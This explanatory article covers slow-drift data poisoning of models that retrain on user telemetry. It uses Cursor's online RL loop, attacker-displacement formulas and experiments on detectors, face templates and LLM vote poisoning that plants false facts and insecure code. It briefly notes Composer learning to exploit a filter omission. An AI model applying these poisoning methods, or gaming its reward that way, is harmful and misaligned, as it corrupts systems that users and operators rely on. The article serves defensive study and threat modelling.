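# Slow-drift poisoning of models that keep learning from deployment data

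## How models learn from their own use, and how that can be exploited slowly

Slow-drift poisoning is an attack on machine-learning models that keep training after release. These models learn from deployment telemetry, which records what people typed, what the model produced, which suggestions people accepted, what they corrected and how they rated the result. Anyone who can use the product can add to these records. An attacker who patiently adds entries that each look unremarkable may shift the model a little in each round of training until, for example, it recommends insecure code or repeats a false claim about a company.

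*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a system at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models and updated some of those models several times a day. At the time, most providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. Cursor's posts describe its process in enough detail to follow step by step. Cursor published its figures before the product was renamed Grok Build, a change that *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November.

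### The training loop

The loop starts with collecting data from users. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with the Tab key or ignores it. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Composer, the company's other model, is an agent that takes an instruction in plain language, then reads files, edits them and runs commands. Software in the editor records how people respond. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who switch on Privacy Mode. With Privacy Mode off, it may store and train on codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets.

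Raw records are no use for training until the operator turns them into labels or rewards. A label is a right answer attached to an input; a reward is a number that scores what the model did. Cursor illustrates Tab's reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$ on average, which simplifies to $p - 0.25$. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when it has better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. (The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.)

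Composer's signal is less direct. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes distilling it from billions of tokens, or word fragments, of user interaction per round. The paper gives no formula, but it reports a 2.28% rise in edits that persist in the codebase and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages, which suggests that these reactions matter to the company.

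Next the operator filters out records it does not want to learn from. One of Cursor's filters threw away examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, until the model learned to exploit the omission.

Next comes the update, one round of training that changes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The update produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of those parameters. Cursor uses reinforcement learning by policy gradient, in which the model acts partly at random and the update makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The mathematics holds only for actions sampled from the model being trained. After each update the old records no longer quite match the model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to collect fresh ones. The short cycle is therefore part of the method, and an operator who slows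 it down to inspect the data makes the training worse.

Before releasing a new Composer checkpoint, Cursor runs it against several evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if it finds no significant regressions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench as tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines per task. The scoring covers correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves in interaction. Cursor also has narrower evaluations of how a model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, copes with interruptions, and refrains from editing code when a user only asked a question. All of these evaluations measure whether the model is useful, so a model that has drifted towards one insecure library could still do well on them.

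CursorBench tasks come from employees, which helps the defender by keeping outsiders' telemetry out of the test. The separation isn't complete, though. Cursor refreshes the benchmark as developers' habits change and describes its evaluation as a hybrid of online and offline methods. An attacker can contribute to whatever the online part takes from live users.

If the candidate passes, Cursor releases it and starts collecting data again. The whole round takes about five hours for Composer. For Tab in 2025, rolling out a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Five-hour rounds allow 33 updates a week, so small losses can add up if each candidate is compared only with its immediate predecessor. For example, if a loss of 0.1 percentage points per round passes the tests as noise, the model could lose more than three points in a week while passing every test.

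### Filters and detectors that retrain on live traffic

Learning from live traffic is much older than language models. Spam filters retrain on arriving mail and on verdicts about that mail. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attack on spam classification to 2008. Nelson and colleagues designed spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trained on these messages, all correctly labeled as spam, came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail.

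A network anomaly detector typically learns the pattern of normal traffic from unlabeled data and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. Normal traffic changes, so the operator retrains the detector on recent data. An attacker can widen the learned pattern step by step until hostile traffic no longer stands out. Researchers nicknamed this tactic the boiling frog. NIST describes the same weakness in detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because sensor readings drift, and an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during training so that the real attack goes unnoticed.

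Cursor's loop gives an outsider more ways to influence the model than either of these. A spammer writes the message but someone else judges it, and a network attacker supplies only traffic. A user of a coding assistant both writes the request and judges the answer. The answer is also open-ended code or text, so there is far more behaviour to shift, and no single error rate would capture the change.

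### Poisoning and concept drift

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as the deliberate injection of crafted malicious samples into a model's training data to manipulate its behaviour. Attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour they change. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance, and NIST considers it usually detectable because standard accuracy measures fall. A targeted attack changes the answers for a few chosen inputs. Subpopulation poisoning falls between the two, shifting the answers for a whole group of inputs that share a feature, such as all questions about one company. Larger groups require more poisoned samples, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed for months has good reason to pick a small one.

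Honest data also change, in the distribution of inputs, $p(X)$, or in the distribution of right answers $y$ given an input, $p(y|X)$. If more programmers start to write in Rust, $p(X)$ changes. If a library retires a function, $p(y|X)$ changes because the same half-written line of code now has a different correct completion. Researchers use the term "concept drift" inconsistently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves it for a change in $p(y|X)$ while the inputs stay the same. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies it to any change in the joint distribution, calling a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the answers "real drift".

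The narrow meaning is more useful for poisoning, since the attacker usually wants to change the answer. That change is also harder to detect. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that detecting it typically takes labelled data, and in a loop like Cursor's the labels are users' reactions, some of which may come from the attacker.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, write incremental drift as a changing mixture. The $j$-th record comes from

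$$p_j = (1-\alpha_j)\,D_0 + \alpha_j\,D_1,$$

where $D_0$ is the old distribution, $D_1$ the new one, and $\alpha_j$ climbs steadily from 0 to 1. Slow-drift poisoning fits the same equation. $D_1$ is then whatever the attacker sends, and $\alpha_j$ climbs only as far as the poison share, the attacker's fraction of the training data. Korycki and Krawczyk judged that the drift detectors of 2020 could not tell the two cases apart, and proposed a detector of their own.

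### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker here is a user, or someone who runs many user accounts, who can send inputs, read the outputs, and accept, reject, correct or rate them. The attacker cannot edit the training code or the weights, or choose which records pass the filter. In NIST's terms, this is query access plus control over part of the training data and its labels, without source code control or model control. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It classes falsified performance reports and false ratings from a network of automated accounts as "live data poisoning", and treats a break-in at the update pipeline or the model registry as a separate threat.

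Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single ordinary user with only prompts and up or down votes could cause lasting changes in a model for all its users. Because its output is partly random, the model eventually produces something the attacker likes, and the attacker rewards it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, also warns that attackers could gradually shift a model by gaming its feedback mechanisms, without compromising internal systems.

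The attacker's main handicap is dilution. At 400 million requests a day and 1.5 to 2 hours a round, Tab received between 25 and 33 million requests per round, so ten thousand hostile ones would make up at most 0.04% of the total. But if honest users sent only 50,000 requests per round about some obscure library, the same ten thousand, all aimed at that library, would make up 17% of the requests about it. This local poison share can be hundreds of times the overall fraction, so a defender who looks only at the overall fraction will underestimate the risk.

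Cursor's illustrative reward gives a rough idea of how large a local share an attacker needs to push a suggestion over the 25% threshold. If honest users accept a suggestion at rate $p$, and an attacker with local share $s$ always accepts it, the recorded rate is $(1-s)p + s$. A suggestion that honest users accept 20% of the time crosses the threshold once $s$ exceeds about 6%, while one they accept only 5% of the time requires about 21%. The attacker therefore needs a larger share to promote suggestions that honest users rarely accept. This calculation uses a simplified reward and leaves out filtering, limits on accounts and training noise.

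### Attacks that resemble it

In standard data poisoning, an attacker damages a model by planting bad samples in its dataset before training. The attacker acts once and has to guess at the effect, while the defender can search a fixed dataset as often as necessary. When a model keeps learning from deployment data, the attacker can test the new checkpoint after every update and adjust, and the evidence is spread across many rounds of telemetry.

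Feedback from honest users also works against the attacker. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more trouble gaming its reward when the feedback comes from people with work to do than when it comes from a benchmark. The same should hold for poisoning wherever users can see that the output is bad, but many honest users will accept insecure code that runs correctly.

To install a backdoor, an attacker trains the model to misbehave only when a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears in the input. The attacker later supplies that pattern. Slow-drift poisoning needs no trigger and changes how the model responds to ordinary requests. An attacker can combine the two by gradually introducing the poisoned data that installs a trigger. Tests on ordinary requests can reveal a general drift but still miss such a trigger.

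False entries in an agent's memory are easier to undo. Many AI agents keep notes between sessions, and the software adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical assistant that recommends a dangerous dose because its memory contains a false patient record. The record does not change the model's weights, so the model has nothing to unlearn once the operator deletes it. Likewise, a model may improve its answer while a user's useful comment is in its input, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that it does not retain the improvement once the comment is gone.

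Deleting training data does not remove its effect on a model's weights. JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, tells its customers that it may keep using a model already trained on their data after the data are deleted. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies a case between memory and weights, in which a service trains a small add-on set of parameters on each query during a conversation. A user can steer those parameters through the choice of queries, but the influence ends with the session, when the service discards them.

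### Why change alone is no evidence of attack

Operators retrain on telemetry so that the model keeps up with change. Libraries retire functions, tastes shift, new users bring new habits, and a model that ignored all this would get worse. A slow attack can produce the same numbers as this legitimate drift. If the acceptance rate for a suggestion rises from 20% to 26%, the cause may be a handful of hostile accounts or a popular tutorial.

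Operators have to decide whether the model should follow a given change in the data, and they can't decide this from the size of the change or from whether an adversary caused it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) deals with attackers who alter their own inputs to get past a deployed classifier, as spammers do when they reword their messages. The filter should learn from this drift even though an adversary caused it.

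Defenders therefore need other evidence. Distribution monitoring uses statistical tests to detect whether and where incoming telemetry differs from earlier telemetry. Provenance is a record of who or what produced each piece of data, which channel it came through, and how it changed on the way. Checkpoint comparison tests a new checkpoint against an older one for unwanted changes in parameters, internal activity or behaviour. The older one is preferably a trusted reference checkpoint that the operator keeps fixed.

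## Estimating how far an attacker can move the model

To estimate how much damage a patient attacker could do, an operator can start with a model that only tracks an average. A few lines of algebra show how far the attacker can move it and how long that takes. The quantities in that calculation also appear in experiments on real detectors and classifiers, although some of those systems don't meet its assumptions.

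### A model that tracks an average

Let the model be a single number $c$, the centre, which follows the average of some measurement in the telemetry. Before each update, a filter discards every record that lies more than $r$ from the current centre. The update then moves the centre a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the average of the remaining records.

The attacker supplies a share $\varepsilon$ of the new data. The strongest push comes from placing every hostile record at $c + r$, right at the edge of what the filter accepts. If honest records average zero, the new data average $\varepsilon(c_t + r)$, and the update gives

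$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\,[\varepsilon r - (1-\varepsilon)\,c_t].$$

The attacker's push, $\varepsilon r$, is the same at every update because the filter moves along with the centre. The pull from honest data, $(1-\varepsilon)c_t$, grows as the centre gets further from the honest average. The two cancel when the displacement reaches

$$c^* = \frac{\varepsilon r}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the filter accepts anything within three standard deviations of the centre, so $r = 3$. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can then move the centre by at most 0.16 standard deviations. With 20% the limit is 0.75, and with 50% it is 3. The factor $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is the number of hostile records per honest one, so to keep the centre shifted by a given amount, an attacker has to keep sending records in proportion to the honest traffic.

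The update size $\eta$ does not appear in the limit. It sets the speed. Starting from zero, the displacement after $t$ updates is

$$c_t = c^*\left[1 - \bigl(1-\eta(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)^t\right].$$

At a 5% share, the centre covers 90% of the distance to its limit in 24 updates with an illustrative $\eta$ of 0.1, and in 242 updates with an illustrative $\eta$ of 0.01. On a five-hour cycle like the one Cursor described for Composer, that takes five days or about seven weeks, respectively. Smaller updates slow the attacker down, but an attacker who persists long enough still moves the centre just as far. If the attacker stops, honest data bring the centre back at a similar pace. With $\eta = 0.01$, half the displacement disappears in 69 updates, or roughly two weeks.

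Part of the limit comes from the filter's movement. If the filter stayed centred on a trusted reference, the attacker could move the centre only by $\varepsilon r$. When the attacker's share is 50%, that is 1.5 standard deviations instead of 3. At 5%, the difference is small. Votes and ratings behave as they would under a fixed filter, even with no filter, because a thumbs-up counts the same wherever the model is.

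This calculation carries over only partly to a neural network. The update above is ordinary gradient descent on one parameter, because the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(c-x)^2$ has gradient $c-x$, so a step of size $\eta$ moves $c$ by $\eta(x-c)$. A large network also settles, if it settles at all, where the gradients from honest and malicious data cancel. But its parameters interact, so a formula this short can't predict that point. For such a model, the calculation shows which quantities matter but provides no guarantees.

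### When the filter rejects honest data

The calculation assumed that the filter never discards an honest record. With bell-shaped honest data and $r = 3$, this is nearly true at the start, when the filter rejects 0.27% of honest records. But as the centre moves to the right, the filter rejects more of the honest records on the left, which were pulling the centre back the most because they were furthest from it.

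Counting only the honest records $x$ that the filter accepts, the pull per honest record is

$$g(c) = E\bigl[(c-x)\,\mathbf{1}\{|x-c|\le r\}\bigr],$$

and the centre settles where $(1-\varepsilon)\,g(c) = \varepsilon r$. For bell-shaped data this pull increases until the centre is about 2.1 standard deviations out, where it peaks at 1.45, and then it weakens. An attacker whose share of the incoming data exceeds about 33% pushes harder than that peak, and the centre never settles.

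| Attacker's share of incoming data | Limit if the filter accepts all honest data | Limit if the filter also rejects honest data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 1.29 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 3.00 | none |

The simple formula is adequate for small shares but badly wrong for large ones. Once the centre has moved six standard deviations, the filter discards almost every honest record, so the attacker is effectively training the model alone. An operator looking only at the accepted data would see nothing odd, because it all clusters around the current centre.

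### Topics with little honest data

A hundred fake ratings among 100,000 honest ones make up 0.1% of the total. If all hundred concern a topic with only ten honest ratings, they make up 91% of that topic's ratings. If honest ratings average 4 on a five-point scale and every fake rating is a 1, the overall average falls by 0.003, which nobody would notice, while the topic's average falls from 4 to about 1.3.

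Topics are clearly separated in a table of ratings, where each has its own row, but not in a neural network, which generalises between related inputs. Honest records about one library may limit how far an attacker can move the model on a similar one. If they don't, the attacker's influence can spread to the first library too. Since the operator does not know how the model groups its inputs, it makes sense to compute the local share at several levels of detail, for example for a programming language, a library and a single function.

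*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) showed the effect of a local share on real data. The detector in the study learned how often one program launches another on the computers of 247 clients, which recorded 22.5 million launches in a day. It assigned each pair of programs a numbered alarm category, with higher numbers for rarer and more suspicious pairs. The attacker controlled one client and wanted to make a particular rare launch look less alarming.

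In one test, the attacker lowered the target's category from 50 to 30 by adding 9,047 other unusual launches. These were 0.04% of the total and about a tenth of what an average client reports. So few were enough because the detector's thresholds are cut-offs in the thin tail of the distribution, so the effect depended on the attacker's share of that tail rather than of all launches. Moving a different target from category 40 to 10 took 345,466 added launches, or 1.5% of the total. Kirichenko and colleagues thought the larger attack should raise an alarm because it made the rarest launches about thirty times as dense, but the smaller one could pass for concept drift.

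### Kloft and Laskov's analysis

Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved the formula for the limit in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They analysed a detector that computes the mean of past data and raises an alarm when a new point lies more than $r$ from that mean. The detector retrains after every point it accepts.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and all the training data, and can add points but cannot change or delete any. Each new point is hostile with a fixed probability $\nu$. Honest points come independently from one fixed distribution whose mean is the detector's starting position, and all lie within $r$ of that position. The initial analysis also assumes that the detector always accepts honest points, which Kloft and Laskov call rather artificial.

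Under these assumptions they proved that the attacker can do no better than place each point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The expected displacement after $i$ new points, in units of $r$, is

$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

where $n$ is the number of points the detector keeps in memory. With $\nu = \varepsilon$ and $\eta = 1/n$ this is the result derived above. They also showed that random variation around the expected value vanishes when $n$ and $i$ are large, so an attacker with a small share can't hope to get much further by luck.

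Of the bound's assumptions, a fixed distribution is the one that deployed models most obviously violate. Honest users change, and the bound then limits the model's distance from the current honest average, not from an old checkpoint. A model may be far from its reference checkpoint even if an attacker caused only a small part of the gap.

Discarding old data helps a model keep up with change, but it also lets an attacker who controls all the new data move the model much faster. A detector that never discards data moves by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii after $i$ hostile points, where $n$ is now the number of points it started with, so moving it three radii takes about $19n$ hostile points. A detector that keeps only a fixed number of points, $n$, moves by $i/n$ radii, so $3n$ hostile points are enough. Kloft and Laskov tried several rules for choosing which old point to discard, including one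 that replaces the new point's nearest neighbour, and the attacker's progress was linear under all of them.

They then dropped the artificial assumption and let the detector reject honest points. In exchange, the operator watches the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a cap $\alpha$, the operator reloads a safe state and suspends learning. The bound, for honest data that are symmetric about their mean, becomes

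$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

At a 5% share this gives 0.053 radii for $\alpha = 0$, 0.058 for $\alpha = 0.5\%$ and 0.17 for $\alpha = 10\%$, so a tight cap nearly restores the simple limit. In the bell-curve example, the filter rejects 0.5% of honest records once the centre is 0.4 standard deviations out, and a cap at that level would stop even an attacker with half the data. However, the operator needs records known to be honest to measure the rate at which the filter rejects them.

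Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of attack on web servers. The attacks needed little displacement because they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary of normal traffic, so the theory predicted critical shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the simulated poisoning failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. The prediction was close, but the detector was a very simple learning system.

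### Slow attacks on a network traffic detector

Most of the classic experiments date from 2008 to 2021 and used systems far smaller than current language models. They remain useful because the researchers could measure both the attacker's effort and the damage. Newer work, such as the 2025 attack by Hillel and colleagues, studies current language models.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector for unusual traffic on a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic on all the links varies most. It treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when the remaining variation is too large. The data came from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes, and was measured in five-minute intervals.

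Before flooding a victim with traffic, the attacker added junk traffic along the route the flood would take. The junk made traffic on that route more variable, so the retrained detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. A week of junk that raised traffic on the route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% rise increased it to 24%. In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week, and after three weeks the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

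*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a weekly retraining in which the operator removes any anomalies the detector has found before training the next version. Each week's junk therefore has to get past a detector trained on the previous week's junk. The short paper *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that the slow attacks needed far less junk traffic than the quick ones and took only moderately longer, which makes them attractive to an attacker worried about detection.

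The numbers don't follow from the displacement formula, because PCA tracks variance instead of an average. A record twice as far from the mean contributes four times as much to the variance, so extreme records have more influence. *ANTIDOTE* also presented a detector that measures spread with medians, and poisoning had little effect on it. The effect of a given amount of poison depends heavily on the statistic the model learns.

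How far an attacker can move the model may also depend on its type. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied online-trained detectors based on autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal data and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. These detectors seemed more robust to poisoning than models in other domains. An operator shouldn't assume that an attack that worked against PCA will work against a neural network, or that one that failed against one neural network will fail against another.

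### Face templates that update themselves

A phone that recognises its owner's face stores a template, a set of numerical descriptions of the owner's earlier images. Some systems add a new image to the template whenever it passes the recognition test, to keep up with changes such as ageing or a new beard. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, simulated an attacker who uses these updates to shift the template until the phone accepts the attacker's face as well as the owner's.

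The experiment used 1,000 attacker–victim pairs from a public set of face images. Each template started with ten images of the victim, and the attacker had one other photograph of the victim. Patterned glasses, added digitally to the attacker's images, made the recognition network represent the attacker's face as similar to the victim's. The attack counted as a success when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's images without glasses. Within ten attempts, it succeeded for over 70% of pairs if the attacker knew the network, and for around 15% if the attacker had to develop the attack on a different one.

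The attack's success depended heavily on the update rule. One version of the system compared a new face with the average of the stored images. With the FaceNet recognition network, the attack on this version succeeded for 9% of pairs after three attempts and 77% after ten. When the system gave recent images more weight, which amounts to a larger update size, success after three attempts rose to 55%. Another version compared the new face with the single closest stored image, and the attack succeeded for 93% of pairs after three attempts. In that version the owner's images do not counteract the planted ones, since one planted image near the attacker's face is enough.

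The simulation favoured the attacker by adding no new images of the owner between attempts, so the attacker's share of the template could climb to half. A phone whose owner unlocks it fifty times a day would collect far more genuine images in that time, provided its update rule stores them.

The system went on accepting the owner and rejecting strangers about as often as before, so ordinary error rates gave little warning of the attack. In earlier experiments by other researchers, which started from five images and discarded old ones, the system rejected the owner more than 40% of the time after five hostile updates. A real owner would have noticed that and enrolled again. An attacker who adds a behaviour without removing the old one is much harder to detect from user complaints.

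Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a detector that measures the angle between consecutive updates, because malicious updates all point towards the attacker's face while legitimate variation is more scattered. It flagged more than 99% of attacks at the second attempt. At the same threshold, it also flagged about one in thirteen pairs of legitimate updates across all the kinds of variation they tested. The rate was one in seven for people putting on glasses or sunglasses, because glasses also shift the template in a consistent direction.

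### Update size and a quiet build-up

In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) studied the effect of update size. They trained simple classifiers of handwritten digits on a stream of examples. In one experiment, a 10% share of poisoned examples raised the error between the digits 6 and 9 from 12% to 25% but affected the overall error much less. Discarding examples that were very implausible under the classifier stopped this attack completely, but the researchers expected such a rule to drive attackers towards subtler and more persistent methods.

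In another experiment, they ran a fast learner alongside one with a learning rate a thousand times smaller and weighted each by its performance on clean validation data. The fast learner's weight was 92% before the attack, fell to 8% during it, when the poison share was 17%, and recovered afterwards. The slow learner held up because the attack was short. If an attacker kept going for months, the slow learner would reach the same limit, only later, according to the formula above.

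These estimates assume that a small hostile contribution produces a small change at the next update. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that violates this assumption. Accuracy barely changes during a long first phase, then drops sharply after a single update.

To see how this is possible, let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\beta$ the learning rate, $S$ the next training batch and $V$ a set of test examples. After one update, the loss on the test examples is approximately

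$$L(V;\theta) - \beta\,\nabla L(V;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(S;\theta).$$

In a healthy model the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so their dot product is positive and the update reduces the loss. The quiet phase moves the parameters to a point where the dot product is strongly negative. The model still answers correctly there, but an update that should reduce the loss increases it.

Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the attacker could make only slight changes to the training images, a poisoned final batch on its own reduced accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. When a quiet phase came first, the drop was as large as 12 points, from 81.3% to 69.4%. When the attacker altered 10% of the images instead of all of them, the drop was still about 6 points.

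In federated learning, many devices compute their own updates and send those to a server instead of their data. In the paper's attack on this setting, the attacker altered the updates themselves over 1,000 steps. A clean batch then cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in a single step.

A user of a deployed assistant could not simply repeat this attack. The attacker in these experiments knew the model's parameters at every step and tailored each contribution to them, while a user sees only outputs. An operator who tests each candidate model before release, as Cursor does, should also catch a collapse on this scale, but one whose system updates live without such tests would not. Still, the result shows that an operator can learn little from a steady accuracy score about how sensitive the model has become to its next update.

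### Documented attempts on deployed systems

There is little public evidence from outside the laboratory. Kirichenko and colleagues noted in 2020 that the media had reported almost no major incidents of data poisoning. Such attacks may be rare, they may fail, or operators may not notice or talk about them.

Google has described one clear case of poisoning through user feedback. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led the company's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups were trying to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. They used the same button as everybody else. Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

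The spammers probably thought this worth trying because their local share was high. Few honest users check their spam folder for misfiled messages, and hardly any would mark real spam as "not spam". The spammers could therefore supply almost all the "not spam" reports about their own campaign, even though Gmail's total feedback is enormous. Bursztein doesn't report how far any of the attempts moved the filter. The scale of the attempts also suggests that they came in bursts, so they are better evidence that attackers target feedback than that slow attacks work.

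Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which people often cite as an example of poisoning, went wrong too quickly to count as slow drift. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and other abusive messages. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability.

Tay went wrong quickly because users could get it to repeat their words, which requires no training, and because whatever it did learn from conversations reached the public without an effective check. In the terms used above, the update size was large, the filter let nearly anything through, and the attackers made up a big share of the conversations that influenced it. They also wanted people to see the result, so they had no reason to be subtle. A slow attacker faces smaller updates, a stricter filter and a smaller share of the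 data, and has to avoid attention.

### What an operator needs to measure

Suppose a topic has a 5% poison share, the filter allows three standard deviations and $\eta$ is 0.01. Each update then moves the centre by at most 0.0015 standard deviations, far too little for the operator to notice when comparing consecutive checkpoints. If harm begins at a displacement of 0.1 standard deviations, the attacker reaches it after 106 updates, or about three weeks at five hours per update.

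If harm begins at 0.2, the same attacker never gets there. In general, to reach a displacement $d$ the attacker needs a share of more than $d/(r+d)$, which is 6.25% in this case. Small errors in the inputs can therefore turn "in three weeks" into "never", and the operator should try a range of values for each of the following:

- **Local poison share.** Estimate how many records one determined person or group could add to a topic per update, and divide by all the records on that topic. Do this for quiet periods as well as for the average day, starting with small topics where a wrong answer would be costly.
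- **The most extreme record that can enter training ($r$).** Votes and ratings have a fixed range. For anything else, find out whether the filter compares new data with a fixed reference or with the current model.
- **Update size ($\eta$).** Train a copy of the model on feedback that all points one way, and measure how far the relevant output moves in one round.
- **Pull from honest data.** Count the honest records on the topic in each update and the share of them that the filter rejects. Consider too whether honest users would notice the bad output and correct it.
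- **Number of updates.** Count the updates since the last comparison with a trusted reference checkpoint.
- **Harmful displacement ($d$).** Decide how far the output could move before someone gets hurt or loses money. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, less than a fifth of the filter's radius was enough.

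## Judging the exposure of language models that learn from users

A language model can learn from users' votes, their requests and the facts they tell it. Researchers have attacked all three channels, mostly in small open models. Their results show roughly how many hostile records an attack takes and which honest data limit it, but they don't give an operator a formula like the one for a moving average.

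### Planting false facts with votes

Hillel and colleagues tested their voting attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. Of the 2,000 rated responses in the training set, 1,800 came from public preference data and represented honest users. The other 200 simulated a hostile user who got the model to give a true statement in some answers and a false one in others, then always voted for the false one. The false statement was easy to elicit. OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers used only to check this step, produced it in 43% of attempts.

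One of the false statements was that the wag, an invented animal, exists. Zephyr picked this statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions about the animal before the training and in 51% after one round. The rate after one round was 65% if the hostile prompts had included the question that other users would later ask. For made-up financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

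But multiple-choice questions overstate what users would see. When the researchers asked openly what a wag (an invented animal) is, or what the stock market was doing, the model went back to its old answers, even with 2,000 hostile votes in a set of 5,000. With 5,000 hostile votes in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, since after only 200 hostile votes the model switched off a security check on web connections in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to change which way it used more often. Operators of coding assistants should therefore worry more about insecure defaults than about made-up facts.

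The training method also matters. Most of these results come from KTO, which trains on single up or down votes. The researchers repeated the test with DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They call the effect comparable, but the model picked the false statement in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports similarly limited success from poisoning 10% of the pairs in a DPO run to make models hostile to AI whenever the subject came up. The attack worked in 30% of tests on a small Pythia model and 7% on a larger Qwen model. Training a model to prefer an answer in a comparison seems to only partly teach it to write that answer.

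Hillel and colleagues trained for a single round. What many rounds would do depends partly on a detail of the loss. For a response $y$ to a request $x$ that received an upvote, the KTO loss is

$$1-\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r-z]\bigr),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before training, $z$ is the model's average drift from that copy, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. The push from one vote is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.10 as $r$ rises from $z$ to $z + 20$. If $z$ is small, $r$ reaches $z + 20$ for a response of 40 word fragments when each fragment is about 1.65 times as likely as in the frozen copy.

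Further votes for an answer the model has already adopted therefore have less and less effect. But many operators would start each round from the latest checkpoint and freeze it as the new $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This resets $r$ to zero, so the same votes regain their full effect. The filter that moved with the centre had the same weakness. Keeping one old copy as the reference through all rounds should limit the total drift better, but it would also hold back changes the operator wants. Hillel and colleagues tested neither arrangement over several rounds.

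### When the number of hostile records matters more than their share

In the voting experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile votes. A hundred votes for false financial news had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed them with 10,000 clean records, the model still chose the false news in 73% of questions.

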